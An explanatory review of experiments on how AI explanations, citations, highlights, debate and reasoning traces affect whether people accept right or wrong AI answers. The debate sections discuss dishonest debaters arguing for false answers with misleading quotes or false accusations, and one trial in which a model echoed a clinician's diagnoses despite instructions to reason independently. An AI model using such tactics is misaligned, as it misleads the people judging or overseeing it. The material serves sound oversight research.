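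These figures don't measure overreliance, because an answer could be right even when the reasoning was flawed. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning places the city in California. People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. If the other answers were also right, every rejection was a mistake, and the doubtful statements mainly increased underreliance.

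Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request. This made no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The questions also seem to have been easy, so the results may not apply to claims that people can't judge from memory.

Other experiments have found benefits from expressing doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes one in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check the answer, and another in which first-person doubt reduced overreliance on wrong answers. These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, because doubt makes people less willing to accept an answer, which helps if the doubt appears mostly on wrong answers and hurts if it appears on right ones.

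The confidence a model's wording conveys needs to match its chance of being right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting the style of explanations to the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and brought their confidence closer to the model's.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

A different approach is to show the AI's verdict only after people have made their own judgment. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement can prompt them to look again. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

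*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on a task in which people looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

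| Condition | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The table gives the share of meals for which people chose the right ingredient. With the forcing designs, people accepted 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the forcing designs also lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right (calculated from the two columns).

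These results combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking a button. Adding a confidence score to the explanation also made no significant difference.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people received an AI's recommendations while assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

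People who answer before seeing an AI's verdict also change their minds easily. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). Participants could then revise each rating after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half of the statements. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a plausible or an obviously poor explanation. Depending on the statement, between 43% and 67% of those who saw only the verdict moved their rating towards it.

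Bare verdicts did less damage than verdicts with plausible explanations. On three of the five statements that the AI got wrong, most people were right before seeing any advice. After a bare verdict, the majority was still right on each of the three, but after a plausible explanation it was wrong on all of them. This fits the DeepMind result that a verdict did the most harm when it came with reasoning. Everyone rated the statements before seeing advice, so the experiment can't show whether rating them first protected people.

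Answering first can also lead people to stick with wrong answers. In one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they might have done much better by copying it. The test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

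Physicians showed the same reluctance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched to the right answer only 64.3% of the time.

None of these experiments compared people who judged a factual claim before seeing the AI's verdict with people who saw the verdict first. The closest evidence on order is *First Impressions* (2026), which found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. This suggests that fact verification tools should show the quotes before the verdict, though opinions about products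 have no right answer, so the study could not measure accuracy.

If a person answers first, the AI should give its own answer without seeing theirs. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which an AI gave its diagnoses either before or after a clinician. Although the researchers had told the AI to reason independently, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. A verifier may take such agreement as confirmation even though the model has only repeated the verifier's judgment.

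## Citations and source text beside an explanation

A reader who doubts an explanation needs evidence to check it against. Many AI products put links or source text next to the explanation, in the hope that people will catch more errors and still work quickly. The experiment by Si and colleagues was too small to show whether passages beside ChatGPT's explanations have this effect. Two larger experiments have since tested the idea, one with links and one with short evidence texts.

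### Links under an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT cited, but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people agreed with 33 of those answers. It was wrong in 13, and people agreed with 9 of those.

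Participants then went through the same questions again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, and asked for sources more often. Over both rounds, ChatGPT provided sources in 47 cases and participants checked them in 30. When they checked the sources for a wrong answer, they reached the right answer seven times and still agreed with ChatGPT four times. One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each following square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by checking the sources.

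The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw one ready-made response from a fictional model called Theta. The response came with an explanation by GPT-4o, three links, both, or neither. Everyone saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

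| What people saw with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Opened a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | – |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 28% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 24% |

Accuracy was low when Theta's answer was wrong, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed. Everyone in the main experiment saw Theta's answer, so the researchers could measure how explanations and links changed people's response to an answer, but not how much accuracy people lost compared with working unaided.

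Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers to 76.9%.

Whether to add an explanation to links therefore depends on how often the model is right. By the tie-point formula, links alone give higher overall accuracy if the model is right on fewer than about 57% of questions, and links with an explanation do better above that. Adding links to an explanation is easier to justify, because accuracy was higher with links both when the model was right and when it was wrong. The gain when it was wrong was only about 6 points, though, a little less than twice its standard error.

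Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but opened none, and 19.5% if there were no links. These figures imply that a little under half of the benefit of links came from cases in which the participant opened none. Some of that may be chance, and people who open links may differ from people who don't. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Links also raised people's confidence in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong.

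When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links were better than many that AI products supply. Kim and colleagues collected them by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why the given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. Such a query could easily favour pages that seem to support the error, but the researchers checked the pages and found that all were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Irrelevant citations, like the random ones Ding and colleagues attached to ChatGPT's answers, would have given readers nothing to check the answers against.

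People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself. GPT-4o's explanations did so for 3 of the 12 wrong answers. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't, so about 70% still accepted the wrong answer despite a contradiction. The researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

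### How often people open sources in everyday use

Outside experiments, people seem to open even fewer sources. Pew Research Center found that 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025 produced an AI summary, and that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked a link inside a summary about 1% of the time, according to Search Engine Roundtable's report on the study. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mainly for questions that need less reading.

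The Decoder reported higher figures from a user study, in which people clicked links inside Google's AI summaries 7.4% of the time on desktop and 19% on mobile. People may open more links when they know someone is observing them. Kim and colleagues' participants checked available sources in 64% of cases when thinking aloud on a video call, but in only 26% in the online experiment.

A low click rate can be reasonable, because errors in many searches do little harm. But people are poor judges of which answers need checking. In *VizCopilot* (2025), a test of a workplace chatbot that displays the documents it draws on, participants checked answers less when the question felt simple, but it often wasn't. They underestimated *q*, the chance that the AI is wrong, in the formula for the cost of checking.

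### Evidence in the same window

Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict and a certainty score from a mid-sized open-weight model, which was right on four of them. The same page had two boxes, each of which opened with one click to show an excerpt from a document the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed points where the claim and the excerpts agreed or conflicted. The third group saw no explanation beyond a sentence restating the verdict and score.

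| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's right predictions | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's wrong predictions | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across the groups, 64% of people opened both texts for every claim, and only three never opened any. Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully with or without an explanation, and that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when evidence is available.

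The experiment can't establish the first conclusion, because every group had the evidence. People might have rejected just as many wrong predictions without it, by using the certainty score or their own knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this study, states that the design does not isolate what each type of explanation contributes, and that the evidence may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations.

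The measure of reliance is also lenient, because a person could avoid a wrong prediction by choosing to do more research, even without noticing an error. Someone who chose more research for every claim would show no overreliance. Participants chose it for 27% of the claims the AI had judged correctly. In a real newsroom, the extra research would take time and would not guarantee a correct verdict.

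The second conclusion is based on the lack of a significant difference, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. People with a verdict explanation used wrong predictions 4 points more often than people with no explanation. With 69 people in each group and four wrong predictions per person, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 12. The explanations that Kim and colleagues tested raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points without links and 8.7 points with them. Both increases fall within that range, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

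The evidence was also unusually helpful. For each of the AI's four errors, it had excerpts that contradicted its verdict. It accepted the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at football's Euro 2020, although one excerpt placed him among "many other captains who wore normal armbands". It rejected the claim that few parts of Northern Ireland have less woodland than Lagan Valley, although one excerpt included the conclusion that the claim was fair. Several excerpts came from articles that had already checked the claim, so reading them was close to reading someone else's verdict. A search on a new rumour would rarely find such text.

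Even so, people used more than a third of the wrong predictions. Some may not have noticed that the excerpt conflicted with the verdict, and others may have judged a claim close enough to the truth.

People probably read less of the evidence because the explanations quoted it. The AI wrongly accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The uncertainty explanation for that claim quoted a passage beginning "Yes, but not all tea bags", so a person who read it had no need to open the evidence. The verdict explanation left those words out and quoted a sentence from the same excerpt about how much plastic most tea bags contain. An explanation can therefore quote its source accurately and still mislead by what it leaves out, and a reader will notice only by opening the source.

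### Why people open text more often than links

The cost-of-checking formula may explain why most people opened the evidence boxes but few opened links. A link leads to a page of unknown length that may not contain the answer. A box opens at once and shows a short excerpt, so checking takes less effort (*c*) and is more likely to reveal an error (*d*). The explanations also cited the boxes by number, so readers knew where each point came from.

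The two experiments differed in other ways that could explain part of the gap. Warren and colleagues presented the task as fact-checking and asked people to imagine they were about to publish their assessments, while Kim and colleagues asked trivia questions. Neither study gave some people links and others text in the window, so neither measured the effect of the format alone. People who opened a box also may not have read the text in it.

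Trust may also affect checking. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations slightly more (0.26). The researchers measured trust at the end, so people may have trusted the AI less because the evidence had revealed its errors. In the extraction experiment by Irons and colleagues, seeing explanations raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the passages or the full article.

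### Numbers as a sign of reliability

Readers also have to decide whether to believe the evidence. Warren and colleagues left out source names so that familiar ones would not sway people, and told participants to assume all the texts were reasonably reliable. Many participants still tried to judge the sources by the texts' format, language and, most often, use of statistics. One wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed that the sources were respectable.

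The tea bag claim shows why it is risky to take exact figures as a sign of a neutral source. One excerpt stated that a single standard tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastic particles into a cup of tea. The figure may well come from a real study, but the excerpt was marketing by a company that sells plastic-free tea bags. The excerpt named the company, so an attentive reader could have spotted the commercial interest. A reader who relied on the exact figure would have trusted the excerpt more than a vaguer text from a source with no commercial interest.

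Showing source names would help with this problem, but only for readers who can judge the sources, and the people who labelled the CONFACT dataset judged them poorly.

### Verbatim quotes

More precise formats point the reader to the exact words or numbers behind a statement. The simplest is a verbatim quote. Software can confirm that the words appear in the source, but confirming that the quote is fair is harder, since the next sentence in the source may qualify it.

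The DeepMind experiment provides the strongest evidence from human participants that quotes help, but the quotes helped when shown without the model's reasoning and verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that quotes protect people who also see an explanation.

*HANSEL* (2026) tested a related format, a tool that selects evidence for a web agent's answer and lets the user explore it. Web agents are AI systems that browse websites to complete a task. People submitted correct answers in 82.1% of trials with the tool and 75.0% without it. The gain was about 7 points both when the agent was right and when it was wrong, so there was no sign that the selected evidence misled people. When the agent was wrong, accuracy was 67.9% with the tool and 60.7% without it. But the differences were not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with as few as 56 trials per interface,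 in which case the overall gain would be four more correct answers.

### Highlighted facts

Highlights can connect an explanation to the text it uses. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, developed a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, which works in three steps:

1. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the facts needed to answer it.
2. It writes its reasoning and puts the same tags around the phrases that use those facts.
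3. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so that a reader can match each phrase in the answer to a fact in the question.

The researchers tested the highlights with 63 students, who judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were right. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had two minutes for each. The text was otherwise identical.

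| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students about 25% faster but much worse at catching errors. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By the tie-point formula, highlights raise accuracy if the model is right on more than about 75% of questions.

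However, the argument depends on the 6-point gain on right answers, which is smaller than its standard error if the students were split about evenly between the two groups. The 17-point loss on wrong answers is more than twice its standard error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that highlights make errors harder to notice, but little evidence that they help people recognize right answers.

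The highlights probably misled students because they marked the parts of the answer that were least likely to be wrong. Suppose a question describes a bus with 40 passengers, 15 of whom get off, and the model adds the two numbers instead of subtracting. The highlights will correctly match 40 and 15 to the question. A hurried reader who checks those matches may feel that they have verified the answer, even though the model used the wrong operation.

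### Values linked to their data

When a text reports figures from a table, software can link each figure to the cell it came from. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call their version of this SymGen. Their main example is a summary of a basketball game:

1. The model receives the game's statistics as a list of named fields, such as the visiting team's city or a player's points, each with a value.
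2. It writes the summary with field names in place of the values. Where an ordinary model would write "Portland", it writes the name of the field for the visiting team's city.
3. Software replaces each field name with the value from the data.
4. When the reader holds the mouse over a number, the interface shows which field it came from.

The model can also write a formula, for example to add the points from two quarters, and the software then does the arithmetic.

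With this method, the model can't miscopy a linked number, because software inserts it. The model can still choose the wrong field, such as rebounds instead of points, or write something false in the words around the number. Three of the researchers checked the links in 20 games and judged more than 99% of them correct. A simpler method, which searches the data for each number after the text is finished, was right less than half the time, because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number.

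To test whether the links help people, the researchers asked 60 crowdworkers to each check four summaries, two with links and two without, against the statistics. In some summaries, the researchers had planted an error by swapping one field for another with a slightly different value. People took 20% less time with the links and were equally likely to identify errors. They also found the task easier and felt slightly more confident.

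The study had only about 120 judgments for each version, so it could have missed a difference in accuracy of around ten points. The planted errors also suited the format, since holding the mouse over a wrong number reveals the wrong field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did not test errors in the surrounding words, such as a summary that gives the right score but calls a close game a rout. Links could hide such errors, as highlights did in the test with students.

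These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A link from a number to its table cell lets a reader verify that number in a second or two. Highlights on the facts in an arithmetic question don't help the reader check the calculation, and a list of web addresses leaves the reader to do almost all the checking. For a factual claim, a link or quote is therefore most useful when it supports the statement that decides the verdict, but a model that gets the verdict wrong may also misidentify that statement.

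## Arguments for both sides and AI debate

A model may give a convincing explanation for a false verdict, so a designer can also show the case for the opposite verdict and let the person compare the two. Making the opposing case requires looking for evidence against the first verdict, which may turn up a decisive statement that the model overlooked. A contrastive explanation presents the two cases side by side, while in a debate each side also responds to the other.

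Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge has to recognize which side has the better case but doesn't need to know the answer. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the core premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

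### When comparing two cases helps

The true case may be more convincing because it fits the evidence, while the false case depends on omitting or inventing evidence. The side arguing for the truth may also point out a flaw that the reader can confirm but would not have found alone. This makes the claim easier to check, because the reader can examine one disputed point instead of a whole explanation.

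In the Einstein example, an opposing text could be written to argue that the family moved to Munich only after his birth. A reader who can check a biography will settle the matter quickly, but one who has only the two confidently worded texts has no way to choose between them.

Let *e* be the share of claims on which the reader can confirm the deciding point, and *g* the reader's accuracy on the remaining claims. Accuracy with two-sided arguments is then

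t = e + (1 − e)·g

If readers can confirm the deciding point on 30% of claims and have to guess on the rest, they are right 65% of the time. If the false case is usually more convincing on the rest, so that *g*, the share they guess correctly, is 40%, they are right 58% of the time. A dishonest debater can lower *g* further by falsely accusing the honest one of errors.

A debate also hides which side the model itself would choose. In the simplest case, people's accuracy is therefore the same whether the model's own verdict would have been right or wrong. An ordinary explanation makes people more accurate in the first case (*r*) than in the second (*w*), so two-sided arguments beat it only if

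t > p·r + (1 − p)·w

They beat the model alone only if *t* is greater than *p*, the model's accuracy. With the figures from the experiment by Si and colleagues (87% and 35%, with the model right on 78% of claims), *t* would have to exceed 76% to beat ChatGPT's explanations. If the model were right on 95% of claims, *t* would have to exceed 84% to beat the explanations and 95% to beat the model.

### Early experiments with stories

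The early human experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. A judge who has no time to read the story is in a similar position to someone who must assess a claim about an unfamiliar subject.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

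The researchers then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with each story to choose between the two answers. Workers saw the story alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments. They were most accurate with excerpts but no arguments. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with excerpts, and 68% to 72% with excerpts and arguments.

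One possible reason is that the two arguments did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments by professional writers. The judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group, 16 people in all. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

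Judges who saw excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for excerpts alone. A payment scheme that encouraged abstaining reduced both right and wrong answers, but the arguments still made no significant difference. With only sixteen judges, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the arguments, although the estimates suggest a small harm.

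The premise of debate held to some extent in this experiment, because annotators rated the arguments and counter-arguments for right answers as better than those for wrong ones, but this didn't make the judges more accurate. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the right answer was that it was deceptive and that the masters were probably bounty hunters, given the trap they had set. Both included quotes from the story, so the judge still had to work out which objection was fair.

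### Hidden text and verified quotes

Debate did better when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. When people played the debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). When AI systems played these roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no sign of a benefit from debate.

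The AI debaters argued poorly. They quoted less than half as much text as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges also rated them worse at engaging with their opponents' arguments. These weaknesses matter because an opponent is useful only if it finds evidence and responds to what the other side wrote.

Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Carro and colleagues add that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results. This supports the premise of debate, because judges would not have benefited if the extra skill had helped both sides equally.

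In experiments where the judge can't see the story, debaters can often use quotes that software has matched to the text. A dishonest debater can still choose a misleading passage but can't invent one. Each quote also gives the judge evidence from the hidden text, so these debates help partly by finding evidence and not only by presenting both sides.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage in earlier studies shrank when the judge could see the passage. This fits two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which judges could see the story and excerpts and gained nothing from the arguments. The sources used in fact verification are often public, so a fair test would compare debate with the sources themselves.

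### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on factual claims that people already have strong opinions about. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim, which someone who trusts masks could easily misjudge, was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

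Each session had five steps:

1. The judge rated a claim as true or false and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100.
2. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time.
3. The judge could question the AI or comment on its arguments.
4. The exchange continued for three rounds.
5. The judge rated the claim again and explained the decision.

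The AI systems could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources. Judges saw only the arguments and citations, not the sources, so they could not check whether a citation was accurate. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
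| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After the sessions, judges' accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges. For sceptical judges it was less than 5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A chart caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics, but the number of sessions is consistent with p = 0.2.

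Debate raised accuracy by 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so the gap between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges. This difference between the groups may be due to chance, since a test of whether the benefit of debate depended on prior beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

Debate also improved judges' sense of how likely they were to be right, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, where judges talked to a single advocate, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by always answering 50%.

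The comparison was not fully randomized. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They were only slightly more accurate before seeing any arguments, but careful people may gain more from reading a debate. The 7-point gain within the debate sessions avoids this problem, although some of it could come from a second chance to answer.

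### Consultancy as a baseline

Consultancy represents what might happen if people relied on one persuasive model that could be wrong. The experimenters decide which side the consultant defends, and therefore how often it is wrong, and the results depended heavily on that choice.

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
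| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |

When a wrong consultant opposed a judge who had been right, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy could only fall in this group because every judge in it was right at first, but losing half of the correct answers is still a serious effect. Right consultants helped about as much as wrong ones did harm, since three quarters of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer.

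Combining the rows shows that judges ended up correct in 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 37% where the consultant was wrong. Both figures were about 61% before the sessions, so a right consultant raised accuracy by about 22 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 23. Consultancy appeared useless overall because the experiment had nearly equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

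Suppose the consultant were right more often and judges responded to it in the same way. Consultancy would match the 70.1% accuracy of debate if the consultant were right on *p*\* of the claims, where

p* = (0.701 − 0.374) / (0.839 − 0.374) ≈ 0.70

If the consultant were right on 90% of claims, judges would be correct about 79% of the time with consultancy, well above the result for debate. The consultant accuracy at which the two methods would tie is uncertain, with a range of about 58% to 83% from sampling error alone if the sessions are treated as independent. People might also trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would help them on most claims but make its errors more damaging.

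Debate's win over consultancy therefore doesn't show that it beats advice from a model that is usually correct. Elasky and colleagues make the related criticism that consultancy is artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have given, so they let the consultant choose its own answer.

A win over consultancy also does not show that debate beats evidence alone. Rahman and colleagues had no group that read the sources without the arguments. In experiments that did include such a group, two-sided arguments did no better than evidence alone. Parrish and colleagues found the highest accuracy with excerpts alone. Contrastive explanations in the GPT-3.5 experiment did no better overall than passages, and the one-turn debate at DeepMind did worse than quotes. Debate is also slow. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took 11 minutes on average, enough time for a person working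 at the pace of Si and colleagues' participants to check four claims with retrieved passages.

A fairer test of the exchange compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a separate case for each side but the two do not respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, made this comparison with a model as the judge. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the gain came from seeing both sides, and replies added at most a few points. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that a short contrastive explanation could provide much of the benefit of a debate.

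### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues ran a newer experiment on subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Participants chose between two statements, read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants had a consultancy session with the same model. All participants were instructed not to look anything up.

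Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

However, the two groups started at very different accuracies, with the debate group below chance. A group that happens to start with an unusually low score is likely to improve somewhat on a second try. After the sessions, the debate group was 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference.

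Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Across all the groups, the paper's tables show that 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6% correct after a debate. This 10-point gain is smaller than the main group's 16 points, but it is a better estimate because it is based on many more people and starts close to chance.

Debate mostly changed wrong answers to right ones. In the main group, 20.7% of people corrected a wrong answer after a debate and 4.3% gave up a right one. After a consultancy, 20.0% corrected a wrong answer and 22.5% gave up a right one, yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57% to 73%. When people then discussed a debate in small groups, their confidence rose by another 5 points, but their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

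Even so, about four in ten people were wrong after reading a debate between two advanced models. In one example, a debater described how the United States restricted Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet. Its opponent replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so there had been nothing to ban. Readers who remember Concorde can dismiss that reply, but those who don't, and who aren't allowed to look it up, have to choose between the two debaters' assertions.

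The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts verified them. For example, they treated as true the background statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ. Such ambiguities could make some reasonable judgments look like errors.

### Two-sided explanations and reasoning traces

Some AI products show users a reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. The trace doesn't necessarily reflect the computation that produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model solved the problem. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show a summary instead of the full trace.

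Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared traces and summaries with one-sided and two-sided explanations. Participants judged answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers recruited high school graduates, expecting them to know enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment.

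The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw the model's answer, including people who saw arguments both for and against it. This differs from a debate, in which the judge doesn't know which side the model would choose.

The main measure was false trust, the share of answers a person accepts that are actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

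| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

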